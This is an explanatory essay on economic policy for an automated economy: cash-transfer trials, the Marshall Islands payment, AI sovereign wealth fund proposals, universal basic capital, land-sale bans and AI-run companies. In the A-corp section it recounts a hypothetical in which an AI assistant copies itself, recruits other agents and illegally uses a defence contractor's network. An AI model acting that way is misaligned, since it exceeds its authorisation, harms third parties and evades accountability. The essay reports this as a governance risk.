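Three large trials have tested what people do with regular, unconditional cash. The American research group OpenResearch, with funding that Sam Altman helped to raise, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month for comparison. In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen and researchers at the German Institute for Economic Research ran a smaller trial and published the results in 2025. About 120 people aged 21 to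 40, all living alone on low or middle incomes, received €1,200 a month for three years, and a much larger group received nothing.

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly paid whole villages. Adults in 44 villages were to receive about $0.75 a day for 12 years. Those in another 80 villages received the same daily amount for two years, those in 71 villages received a lump sum of about $500, and 100 villages received nothing.

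The trials give little support to the common objection that people will waste cash. American recipients increased their spending most on food, rent and transport, and also gave more to friends and relatives. German recipients saved a substantial part of the money. In Kenya, people started more businesses in villages that received the lump sum or expected 12 years of payments. *Beyond Cash*, by Nematova and Ryu, cites a United Nations review of Asian and Pacific schemes that found that food security and school attendance improved, although results varied between programmes.

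The objection that cash stops people working has more evidence behind it, at least in the United States. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who received OpenResearch's payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. They received $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, but their other income was about $1,500 a year lower, a loss of roughly 13 cents for each extra dollar. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and did not find better jobs on average.

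The other two trials found no overall reduction in work. The Germans worked about 40 hours a week with or without the payment. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that Kenyans moved from wage labour to self-employment, but their total hours did not fall. Growiec and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that trials generally find gains in wellbeing and income security and limited harm to labour supply. Anthropic cites studies finding that longer unemployment insurance benefits also did little to discourage job searches in the 2008 recession and the pandemic.

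How much a reduction in work matters depends on how far automation has gone. While some essential tasks still need people, the American result matters because fewer hours mean less output and less tax revenue. Under full automation it hardly matters, because a machine could do the same work for less. Requiring people to work would then produce nothing of value.

German recipients reported greater life satisfaction and better mental health. In the American trial, stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but the improvement had largely faded by the second.

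These results are limited evidence about a permanent payment in an automated economy. Recipients in Texas knew that the money would stop after three years, so giving up a career would have been reckless. Expectations clearly mattered in the Kenyan trial. After two years, people in villages promised 12 years of payments had received as much as people in villages promised two, yet they had started more businesses. Many had pooled their payments in savings clubs, whose members take turns to collect the whole pot. People who could count on a payment for life might take more risks or might work much less, and a three-year trial can't show which.

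The trials also relied on outside money. Nobody in Illinois or Bavaria paid higher taxes to fund them, so the results don't show how taxpayers would react. A thousand recipients scattered across two states can't move rents or wages, whereas a payment to everyone could. The Kenyan trial is better in this respect because it covered whole villages, but donors abroad still supplied the cash. In all three countries, most recipients were adding the payment to a wage, and none had to live on it in an economy where nobody could find work.

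This last limitation matters most for the objection that jobs provide more than money. Work also gives people a routine, colleagues, status and a sense of being useful. Anthropic's framework states that "there is dignity in work" and that financial support is necessary but not sufficient. The German gains in wellbeing don't show that an income can make up for losing these benefits, because most of the recipients kept their jobs.

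Supporters of a floor can reply that if automation takes people's jobs, they will lose the routine and status of work whether or not the state pays them, and without the payment they will also be poor. A floor also lets people do work that no employer would fund, such as caring for a parent or running a youth club. Governments could encourage this with higher payments, which Anthropic suggests for displaced workers who take up roles in areas such as child care, elder care and ecosystem restoration. But anyone who can't live on the basic payment would again have to work, so such a supplement is compatible with a floor only if the floor is adequate by itself.

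### A national payment in the Marshall Islands

In November 2025 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of about 40,000 people, began paying every citizen who lives there. The payment, called Enra, comes every three months regardless of income or employment.

| Payment | Recipients | Amount each |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 33,119 | $201.92 |
| March 2026 | 40,610 | about $160 |
| May 2026 | about 41,000 | about $200 |
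| August 2026 | 40,714 | $215.85 |

The first and last rows come from the Marshall Islands Journal's *Enrā week in RMI* and *Enra payment distributed*, and the others from Johnson (2026). The March payment fell by a fifth because the government was dividing a fixed $6.6 million and 7,500 more people had registered. A World Bank grant restored the amount in May. That month officials also began checking travel records and removed about 410 people who had been abroad for more than 90 days without an accepted reason.

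The money comes from a trust fund that the United States helped build under the Compact of Free Association, a treaty that also covers defence. The fund held $1.77 billion at the end of July 2026. Its committee has approved $32.5 million for the fiscal year that began in October, including $32 million for the payments, according to the Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Trust Fund Committee Approves Fiscal Year 2027 Individual Support Distribution* (2026). Divided by the number of recipients in August, the $32 million comes to about $196 per person each quarter.

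Enra is universal and unconditional, but it is far too small to live on. It pays about $800 a year, roughly 6 per cent of the average wage in formal jobs, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). Even so, the government budgeted 8.1 per cent of GDP for it in the first year. Raising the payment to half the average formal wage would cost about $270 million a year, or four-fifths of GDP. Growiec and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no country had permanently introduced a UBI. Whether Enra is an exception depends on whether "basic" means enough to live on.

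Marshallese taxpayers don't fund it either. The treaty caps withdrawals at 4 per cent of the relevant account's average balance over three years, which protects the fund but ties the payment to investment returns. American members of the fund's committee can also, in effect, veto its decisions. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that this leaves the country exposed to foreign decisions and to the markets.

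Researchers do not yet know how Enra has affected work, welfare or emigration, as Nematova and Ryu wrote in November 2026. Johnson reports that shops and restaurants fill up after each payment, but that shows only that people spend the money. The IMF wants the government to replace Enra with help for the people who need it most, and warns that such payments are hard to scale back once they begin. That difficulty is an advantage for anyone worried about losing their income permanently, though it would not stop the American members from using their veto.

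## The view that people should own a share of the capital

People who live on a basic income depend on the state to keep collecting the tax and paying it out. Supporters of shared ownership would rather give people a claim on the machines, so that part of the machines' income belongs to them from the start. These supporters disagree about who should hold that claim. Some want a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for services or dividends to residents. Others prefer universal basic capital (UBC), under which people hold the assets themselves.

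### Five degrees of control

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give ordinary people over the capital that produces the income.

| Arrangement | Who owns the capital | What control people have |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | None |
| UBI | Private owners | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate the owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The government they elect can also vote as a shareholder |
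| UBC | Each citizen | They collect dividends and vote their shares themselves |
| UBC with kill switches | Each citizen | They can also shut down their own machines |

The differences would matter if, for example, a robot company moved its factories and headquarters abroad. A government that funded a UBI by taxing the company would lose much of the revenue. A sovereign wealth fund that owned a tenth of the company would still receive a tenth of the dividends and cast a tenth of the votes. Under UBC the dividends would go straight to citizens, so their own government could not simply spend the money on something else.

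In the last, deliberately extreme step, each citizen would own some valuable equipment, fitted with a device for directing it, switching it off or even destroying it. Trammell and Ho compare switching it off to workers withdrawing their labour in a strike. They acknowledge immense risks in building such devices into critical infrastructure, and offer the idea mainly to show what direct control would mean. An attacker who gained access to enough of the devices could stop the machines that supply everyone's food and power.

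The order is not strict. A state fund that votes 30 per cent of a company's shares as a block may influence it more than millions of people who own one share each and never vote. UBC could also consist of non-voting shares, which would give people an income but no say in how the company is run.

### Why the state might supply capital instead of cash

People could use a UBI to buy shares, bonds or a family farm, so the case for ownership is not enough to justify the state choosing it for them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might do so.

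The first is that people may save too little or invest badly, partly because they are used to being able to earn a living and trust the state to look after them. A simpler problem is that someone whose UBI only just covers food and rent has nothing left to invest, however prudent they are.

The second reason is that concentrated ownership can harm people other than the buyer and seller. If a few people owned most of the machines, including drones that could build more drones, they might gain undue power over everyone else. Wide ownership would protect the whole population, but a person deciding whether to buy a share has little reason to consider that benefit, so people left to themselves would buy too few shares.

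The third reason is cost. A large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, and can vote on behalf of millions of people who would struggle to coordinate. The state might also be able to install kill switches more cheaply than individual shareholders could.

The second and third reasons conflict. Economies of scale favour one large fund, but such a fund concentrates control in the government, which is a problem for anyone who wants wide ownership to protect against concentrated power.

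### How the Sanders bill would work

The most detailed proposal for a fund is a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It would make large AI companies pay a tax in their own stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep their shares but would then own half of the company. The fund would receive half of each class of share, so founders could not keep control by holding a class with extra votes.

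The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that also did other business would have 90 days to separate the two, and only the AI part would owe the tax. The bill also has rules to stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving their headquarters abroad. A company whose receipts rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half its equity.

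Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill would also require a company to give the fund a matching share for every new share it issued. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund, raises $10 billion by selling new shares. The fund's stake would rise from $50 billion to $55 billion, and the earlier private owners' stake would fall to $45 billion. Half of the new money would in effect go to the fund, so companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to invest less.

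A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than four from one party. They would serve five-year terms, could hold no stake in the companies, and could lose their posts only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists of candidates for four seats and the House speaker the lists for the other three, so a party that controlled both chambers would draw up every list.

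The commission would cast the fund's votes and appoint as many directors as those votes allowed. Half the votes are enough to block any decision that needs a majority, and will often be enough to pass one, because some private shareholders don't vote. The bill sets five goals for the commission: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's directors could pursue these goals even at the expense of the company's profits. The list doesn't include high returns, although the public's dividend would depend on them.

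The justification for taking the stock is that AI models get their value from books, art, code and conversations that the public produced. That argument is strongest for companies that train models on such material and harder to apply to chip and robot makers, which the bill would tax at the same rate.

### What the dividend would buy

According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,024 for each of 341.8 million residents. But that is only 6.4 per cent of the one-person poverty line of $15,960. A household of four would receive about $4,100, or 12 per cent of its poverty line.

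Paying everyone the full one-person poverty line from a 5 per cent dividend would take a fund of about $109 trillion, almost 16 times as large. If the shares rose in value by 15 per cent a year after inflation, on top of the dividend, the fund would reach that size in about 20 years. It could then provide an income floor for people who lost their jobs in the 2040s, but it would do little for anyone who lost one next year.

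Norway's fund holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect, compared with about $20,500 per resident for Sanders's fund. Spending 3 per cent of the Norwegian fund each year would provide about $11,700 per citizen, nearly three-quarters of the American poverty line. Norway built the fund from oil revenue and spends the returns on public services. Alaska, which also has an oil fund, pays residents a cash dividend, set at $1,200 for 2026.

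The 5 per cent is also less certain than the press release suggests. The bill says only that this amount is "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would still have to vote to spend it. Congress could also divide the money between cash payments and services such as health care and housing, which would make each person's payment smaller.

Sanders expects the fund's cash to come from company dividends, but concedes that many AI companies do not yet make a profit, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year for the fund to collect $350 billion. If they paid out 1 per cent of their value, each resident would get about $205.

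Selling shares could make up the difference. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell them, but the bill bars only payouts that "require" a sale. The LPE Project, which supports the tax, expects the fund to sell shares regularly and to borrow against its holdings. Regular sales would provide money sooner but would reduce the stake that gives the public its votes and future dividends.

### Objections and replies

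Many critics worry that politicians would misuse the fund. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* points out that Russia has drained its national fund to pay for the war in Ukraine, and that even Norway has struggled to keep politics out of its investments. It says abuse on Russia's scale is unlikely in the United States, but that hundreds of billions of dollars would tempt officials. The bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter and would forbid it from bailing out AI companies. Sanders replies that the commission would at least answer to the public, whereas a handful of company owners now make these decisions alone.

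Owning the companies could also make the government a worse regulator of them. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) raised this problem over a proposed 5 per cent government stake in OpenAI, which would give officials a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. A 50 per cent stake would make the conflict much worse. If millions of people relied on the dividend to pay their rent, a government would find it harder to stop a dangerous but profitable product. A commission that blocked automation to protect jobs would also reduce the dividend income available to people who had already lost their jobs.

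Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that it would be better for public institutions to build AI themselves. Its example is Apertus, a Swiss model that is well behind the best commercial systems but more transparent. Apertus shows how a public alternative might pressure companies to behave responsibly. Such a model would give the public more control over AI but would not provide anyone with an income.

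The size of the stake is another concern. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* notes that Norway's fund owns no more than 10 per cent of any company. That fund also spreads its money over thousands of companies, while Sanders's would own half of every large company in one volatile industry. His office says that if share prices fall, the companies, not the government, will bear the losses. He told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money even if a bubble burst. That is true in the sense that taxpayers would not have bought the shares. But if the fund lost half its value, the 5 per cent payment would fall from $1,024 to $512, which would be a loss to anyone who relied on it.

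Reason also argues that government control would slow innovation, and that ordinary savers already benefit from AI. It cites a Fidelity report that the average balance in workplace retirement accounts was 11 per cent higher in early 2026 than a year before. Those gains are little help to people without an account, or to the poorer half of American households, who own hardly any shares. The concern about innovation applies more to new companies than to established ones, because the tax cannot change investments that people have already made, but anyone backing a new company would know that they would lose half of it if it succeeded.

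About seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 agreed that AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, according to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. Schena, who has studied such funds for nearly 20 years, thinks the plan would need consensus, discipline and strong governance, and sees little of any of them in Washington.

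The bill, S. 4825, has made little progress. By mid-August it had one sponsor and was still in the Senate Finance Committee, which received it the day it was introduced (BillTrack50, 2026). Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

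OpenAI's 13-page *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) is much less specific. It proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in growth from AI. The fund could buy "diversified, long-term assets" and pay returns directly to citizens. Governments and AI companies would "work together to determine how best to seed the Fund". The document gives no size, contribution formula or payout rule, and describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Tech Policy Press criticises the mechanisms as vague.

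For people who need a steady income, OpenAI's diversified fund would be safer than Sanders's proposal, because a fall in AI shares would affect only part of the fund. But OpenAI does not propose giving the public votes on what AI companies build, which is a large part of Sanders's purpose.

Axios reported that by July OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5 per cent of the company, and hoped other AI companies would contribute a similar share. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. If every company covered by Sanders's estimate gave 5 per cent, the fund would hold $700 billion, and an annual dividend of 5 per cent of the fund would pay each resident about $102. Sanders told the Associated Press that offers of this size were a way to "buy off the public".

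What the fund owns could matter as much as its size. If chips and robots earn nearly all income, as Growiec and colleagues expect under full automation, a fund that held only companies that make AI models could miss most of the gains, unless those companies also owned a great deal of hardware. Sanders's bill covers data centres, chips and robots, so it is better designed in this respect than a fund limited to those companies.

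### Investment accounts for children

All of these funds would leave the shares with the government, and Stanford objects to the current proposals for this reason in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*. The United States already has a programme that puts shares in individuals' names. Trump Accounts are investment accounts for children under 18, and nearly 70 million existed by October 2026, after the Treasury began opening them automatically. About 27 million had received money, according to Victoria in *Nearly 70 Million Children Now Have Trump Accounts*.

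The government contributes $1,000 for each citizen born between 2025 and 2028, but only if a parent or other qualifying adult requests it. Michael and Susan Dell gave as many as 25 million older children $250 each, starting in the poorest areas. Families, friends and employers can together contribute up to $5,000 a year per child.

Trump Accounts passed $9 billion in late 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Trump Accounts Draw $1B From Families and Friends* (2026) explains that this total includes commitments as well as deposits. Divided among 70 million children, it comes to about $129 each.

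A single government deposit won't provide a living, even with exceptional growth. At 15 per cent a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $12,400 after 18 years. Spending 4 per cent of that annually would provide $495 a year. A family that also contributed $5,000 at the end of every year would have about $392,000, and spending 4 per cent of that annually would provide an income almost equal to the poverty line for one person. The accounts could therefore widen the gap between children whose parents have money to save and other children.

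Donors could narrow the gap. According to Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions*, the accounts have been able to hold donated shares in individual companies since September, and Elon Musk has said he plans to give every child in America a share of his rocket company SpaceX in 2027. In Trammell and Ho's terms, such gifts combine philanthropy with UBC, because the children would own the shares but would have no right to receive more.

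The programme also excludes today's adults, who would be the first to lose their jobs, and it does not ensure that the capital lasts. Children cannot withdraw the money until they turn 18, but can then use it for purposes such as tuition, a business or a deposit on a home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump Accounts* (2026). Those may be good uses for someone with a career ahead of them, but in an economy without wages, a person who had spent the whole account on a degree would have no dividends to live on.

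The Trump administration has considered putting AI shares into these accounts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers that option, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would rather have a sovereign wealth fund, TAG24 reported.

### How basic capital grows, and why people could not sell it

Growiec and colleagues see two advantages in UBC over a cash payment: it reduces inequality of ownership directly, and it grows with the capital stock without a separate indexation rule. To illustrate both, suppose ten people own $1 million of capital, which earns 5 per cent a year. One person has $910,000 and the others have $10,000 each.

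Under UBC, everyone gives up 20 per cent of their capital, and the state divides it equally. Under a UBI, everyone keeps their capital and pays a 20 per cent tax on its income, which funds a $1,000 payment to each person. The table shows what happens if all holdings then grow tenfold but the UBI stays at $1,000 and the tax rate falls to match.

| | Richest person | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
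| Capital under UBC | $748,000 | $28,000 |
| Capital under UBI | $910,000 | $10,000 |
| Income at first, under either scheme | $37,400 | $1,400 |
| Income after tenfold growth, UBC | $374,000 | $14,000 |
| Income after tenfold growth, fixed UBI | $446,900 | $5,900 |

The two schemes start with identical incomes, but UBC then keeps pace with growth while the fixed UBI falls behind. Keeping the tax at 20 per cent and paying out all the revenue would produce the same incomes as UBC, but a legislature would have to maintain that rule against lobbying from the people who pay the tax. Growiec and colleagues also suspect, though they call this speculative, that high capital taxes give owners more reason to hide their wealth or move it abroad.

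Recipients of UBC will keep their share of all capital only if they can afford to reinvest. Suppose capital returns 15 per cent a year and the total stock grows by 10 per cent. Recipients who spend a third of their return and reinvest the rest will hold a steady share. If they need the whole return for food and rent, their holding will stay the same size while the total grows, and after 20 years their share will be only about 15 per cent of what it was. For people who have no other income, the state would therefore have to make the initial gift of shares large enough that they could reinvest part of the return, or keep giving them new shares.

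Growiec and colleagues describe one scheme in which large companies would transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. To discourage companies from leaving, the contribution would depend on how much each one sold in the country. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still owe its contribution for as long as it kept selling there.

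Economists Korinek and Lockwood, whose work Growiec and colleagues survey, see broad ownership of AI companies as insurance. If automation destroys wages, the shares should become very valuable when people need them most. If it does not, the shares may perform poorly, but people will still have their jobs. The insurance works best if people receive the shares early, before prices reflect how much labour AI will replace.

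Growiec and colleagues insist that people must not be able to transfer their UBC holdings or accumulate more than their own, arguing that the scheme would otherwise stop reducing inequality. In the example, each of the nine poorer people receives $20,000 of shares. If all nine sold them to the richest person to pay for an operation or clear a debt, that person would own $928,000 of the $1 million, more than before the scheme began. The sellers would have spent the money and would again have almost no income. Many Russians similarly sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the 1990s.

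The ban on accumulation would also rule out inheritance, since an heir would then have two holdings. When someone died, their holding would presumably return to a common pool and fund holdings for people born later. A holding would therefore be closer to a lifetime right to an income than to ordinary property.

People could still have some choice about how to invest their share. Growiec and colleagues cite a forerunner, the economist John Roemer's 1994 design for a market-socialist economy, in which citizens would have received coupons to invest in mutual funds. They could have moved their coupons between funds but not sold them for cash.

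## The view that law should limit who may own and sell scarce resources

Shares that nobody can sell could give people a lasting income, but automated buyers might still outbid them for the land and energy they need to live. Some economists would therefore stop people from selling scarce resources to AI systems, and some legislators would stop AI systems from owning anything. Some legal scholars would instead let AI systems manage assets, but only through companies that the state can identify, sue and tax.

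### A reservation for people

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider a future in which people do not or cannot own the most capable AI systems. These systems trade and multiply on their own account, and bid up the price of anything in fixed supply until most people can't afford it.

People would start with the advantage of already owning land and other scarce factors, which are inputs that nobody can produce more of as demand rises. If the law prohibited people from transferring these holdings, they could keep using them however high the price went. A family that lives on its own land pays no rent, so it would keep its home even if rents rose tenfold. Korinek and Stiglitz call the result a human "reservation".

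Energy needs a different rule because a household uses it up and has to get more. Korinek and Stiglitz would give people permanent rights to use it. Suppose a household has a right to 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $1,500 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the price rose tenfold, the household would still get the same amount of electricity, which would then be worth $15,000.

Alternatively, the government could pay people an income and regularly adjust it for the prices of scarce factors. In this example, it would raise the payment from $1,500 to $15,000. The household could then insulate its home, use half as much electricity and keep $7,500. But this is an income floor with a special price index, so it depends on the government continuing to raise the tax. The right to electricity avoids that problem but covers only the energy a household uses directly. Its food, clothes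 and medicine also take energy to make, so their prices would rise too.

The proposal takes up two paragraphs at the end of a long paper, in a part Korinek and Stiglitz describe as more speculative than the rest. They do not specify how much land each person would keep or explain what would happen to people who own none. About a third of American households rent their homes. A ban on sales can't help tenants until the state gives them a holding to protect, so a reservation that covered everyone would first require a large redistribution of land or housing rights.

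### Why people would sell

Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why people would be tempted to sell scarce resources. People may be less patient than AI systems, and so put less value on income decades from now. AI systems may also earn more from the same resource, which would let them outbid any human buyer.

Suppose a family owns a house on a plot that other families would rent for $10,000 in the first year, and that rents rise by 6 per cent a year. The value of an asset whose income grows steadily is:

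Value = first year's income / (required return − growth rate)

The required return measures impatience, since someone who wants 10 per cent a year to wait for their money is less patient than someone who accepts 8 per cent.

| | First year's income | Required return | Value of the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family | $10,000 | 10% | $250,000 |
| A more patient AI buyer | $10,000 | 8% | $500,000 |
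| A more patient AI buyer that also earns more from the land | $15,000 | 8% | $750,000 |

The family sells their plot for $750,000, three times what it is worth to them, and invests the money at 8 per cent, which gives them $60,000 a year. AI buyers have pushed the rent for a similar plot up to $15,000 a year. The family pays that and spends the other $45,000 on everything else.

They live better than before for about 24 years, until the rent takes up the whole $60,000. Thirty years after the sale, the children inherit the original $750,000. It still brings in $60,000 a year, but renting the plot their parents sold now costs about $86,000 a year, and buying it back would cost $4.3 million. If their parents had kept the plot, the children could live there rent-free.

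The parents could have protected their children by letting the fund grow as fast as rents. But in the first year, that would have meant reinvesting $45,000 of the $60,000, leaving only enough for the rent. Unless the family moves somewhere cheaper, spending any of the windfall on other things would leave the children with a fund that has not kept up with rents.

The sale does harm only because rents keep rising. If rents stayed at $15,000, the AI buyer would pay just $187,500, and an 8 per cent return on that sum would cover the rent forever.

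### What a ban on sales would cost

A complete ban on sales would make it very hard to borrow against a home, because a lender could not sell it if the owner defaulted. A ban on sales to AI systems alone would restrict borrowing less. If human buyers would pay $250,000 for the plot, a bank that lends 80 per cent of the price would offer the family $200,000, compared with $600,000 if AI systems could also buy. The family would lose $400,000 of credit, much as it would lose credit under a ban on pledging a UBI, but the smaller loan would also make it less likely to lose its home.

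The narrower ban would let people move by selling to one another. But as with tradable UBC shares, some sellers would spend the money, and a few rich families could end up with most of the land. A law could require sellers to buy another home within a year, but this would inconvenience anyone who wanted to emigrate or rent.

Short leases might be a good compromise for spare land. An owner could lease a field to an AI company for five years at the full $15,000 a year, then take it back or raise the rent. The law would have to limit how long leases last, because a 99-year lease is nearly the same as a sale. It would also have to treat homes differently, since people who lease out their only home must find somewhere else to live.

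The economy would lose some output. In the example, each protected plot produces $5,000 less in the first year than it would if an AI bought it. A rich society could easily afford that for homes and some farmland, but protecting every site suitable for a power station would cost much more.

The gap between $250,000 and $750,000 also gives people a strong reason to evade the ban. An AI system could pay someone to buy the land and follow its instructions. More importantly, a company with rich human owners and AI managers could earn as much from the land as an AI system working for itself, so it could bid as much. A ban that applied only to AI systems would not stop it from outbidding the family, so an effective ban would have to cover ordinary companies too.

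Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote that their proposal assumes AI systems will not override people's property rights. They think people might keep control of systems that are only somewhat more intelligent than they are, for example by threatening to switch off the computers. They compare people facing far more intelligent systems to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

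### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

Legislators could also restrict who may buy scarce resources. A legal person is a human being, company or other entity that can hold property, make contracts and sue in its own name. If an AI system is not a legal person, nobody can transfer land to it.

| State | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies AI legal personhood | Law since 2022 |
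| North Dakota | Denies AI legal personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies AI legal personhood | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the definition of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Denies AI legal personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | Bars AI from owning property or leading a business | In a House committee |
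| Missouri | Bars AI from owning property or managing a company | Senate committee hearing in March 2026 |

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) covers the three oldest laws, the challenge in Utah and the Oklahoma vote, and also lists bills in South Carolina and Washington. The law firm Orrick dates Tennessee's law to 23 April. Oklahoma's bill was awaiting a Senate vote at its last recorded action on 21 April, according to Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026). HPPR reported in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, may bring back some of his ideas on AI in new bills. Details of the Ohio bill come from Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), and details of the Missouri bill come from KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

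Only the Ohio and Missouri bills mention property expressly, and none of the sponsors seems to have considered land prices. They usually worry that companies will blame their software for harm. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", and *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes a similar plan to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility because they used AI. Tennessee's sponsors also cited AI chief executives and chatbots on election ballots (Tennessee House GOP, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

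### How a company run by AI could still own land

These laws leave a large gap because companies remain legal persons. LegiPlex explains that Tennessee's definition of "person" excludes AI but includes corporations. According to BillTrack50, Oklahoma's bill would also leave the status of existing companies unchanged.

Someone could therefore set up a limited liability company, give an AI system authority to run it, and let it decide what land to buy. The company would own the land, not the AI system, but the system would control it for as long as the company's human owners left it in charge. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, a 2023 paper in *Science* argued that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI from running a company.

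The Ohio and Missouri bills are meant to close this gap by barring AI systems from leading companies. But a company could appoint a human director who approves whatever the system recommends, and a court would find it hard to distinguish that director from one who takes good advice.

Delaware may go in the opposite direction and create a type of company designed to be managed by AI, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay, who runs the legal technology firm Norm AI and co-wrote the *Science* paper, described it in Fortune (2026). An AIC could hold and sell property, take on debts and sue, all at the direction of an AI agent. It would have one member, a person or another company, who must keep it adequately funded. The member would not be liable for the AIC's debts unless the member failed to fund it adequately or used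 it for fraud or a wilful violation of law.

Delaware's legislature could take up a bill when it returns in January 2027 that would let an AI system manage land through a Delaware company without even a nominal human manager. The state would first test the idea for 30 months under a committee that decides which AICs to admit. AICs could not run banks and would have to tell the people they deal with that they are autonomous, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

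### The case for registering AI-run companies

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that letting AI agents hold assets through such companies would make them easier to govern. They worry that when an agent causes harm, nobody may be able to tell which one did it. In their example, a man asks an AI assistant to speed up his home internet. It makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network illegally. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and none of the others accepts responsibility.

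Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own and AI agents run. Its founder would disclose who owns it and give an AI manager a cryptographic key, a secret code that proves the manager's authority. The manager could give other agents more limited permission, for example to spend up to $100. Before dealing with an agent, a bank or shop would check its credentials against a public register. If the agent tried to spend $200, the payment would fail.

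Anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's act. A victim could sue the company for its assets and trace its human owners. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could make them pay more if they had underfunded the company or used it for fraud.

Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to supervise their own agents. An agent needs money and computing power for whatever it is trying to achieve, so a company that loses its assets in lawsuits can achieve less. Its managers therefore have a reason to avoid causing harm and to stop other agents from wasting its money. This argument requires AI systems to pursue reasonably stable goals, though they need not feel fear or desire. Hadfield and Koh cite research disputing whether language models have stable preferences, and warn that developers can't be sure what their agents are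 trying to achieve. A fine might have little effect on an agent whose goals changed from one task to the next.

Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its credentials, and criminals may prefer not to check. They would eventually require AI agents that act in public to be registered and businesses to verify the registration.

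### Would A-corps end up with most of the wealth?

A-corps that are good at business would accumulate assets, which might leave AI systems in control of much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, there is a good chance that the profits from automation will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and use the money to support people who lose their jobs, or to fund a UBI. Taxes might also discourage work less among AI systems than among humans, because an AI system may have no interest in leisure.

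This reply is strongest on tax collection. A tax office that knows which company holds an asset, and who owns the company, is much more likely to collect than one trying to trace anonymous software. But the claim about leisure leaves out the human owners, who would still bear the tax and could invest elsewhere if it were too high.

Who owns A-corps also affects inequality. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it down, or let its AI managers use some of the assets for their own goals as a kind of salary. Either way, families without shares would still depend on the tax.

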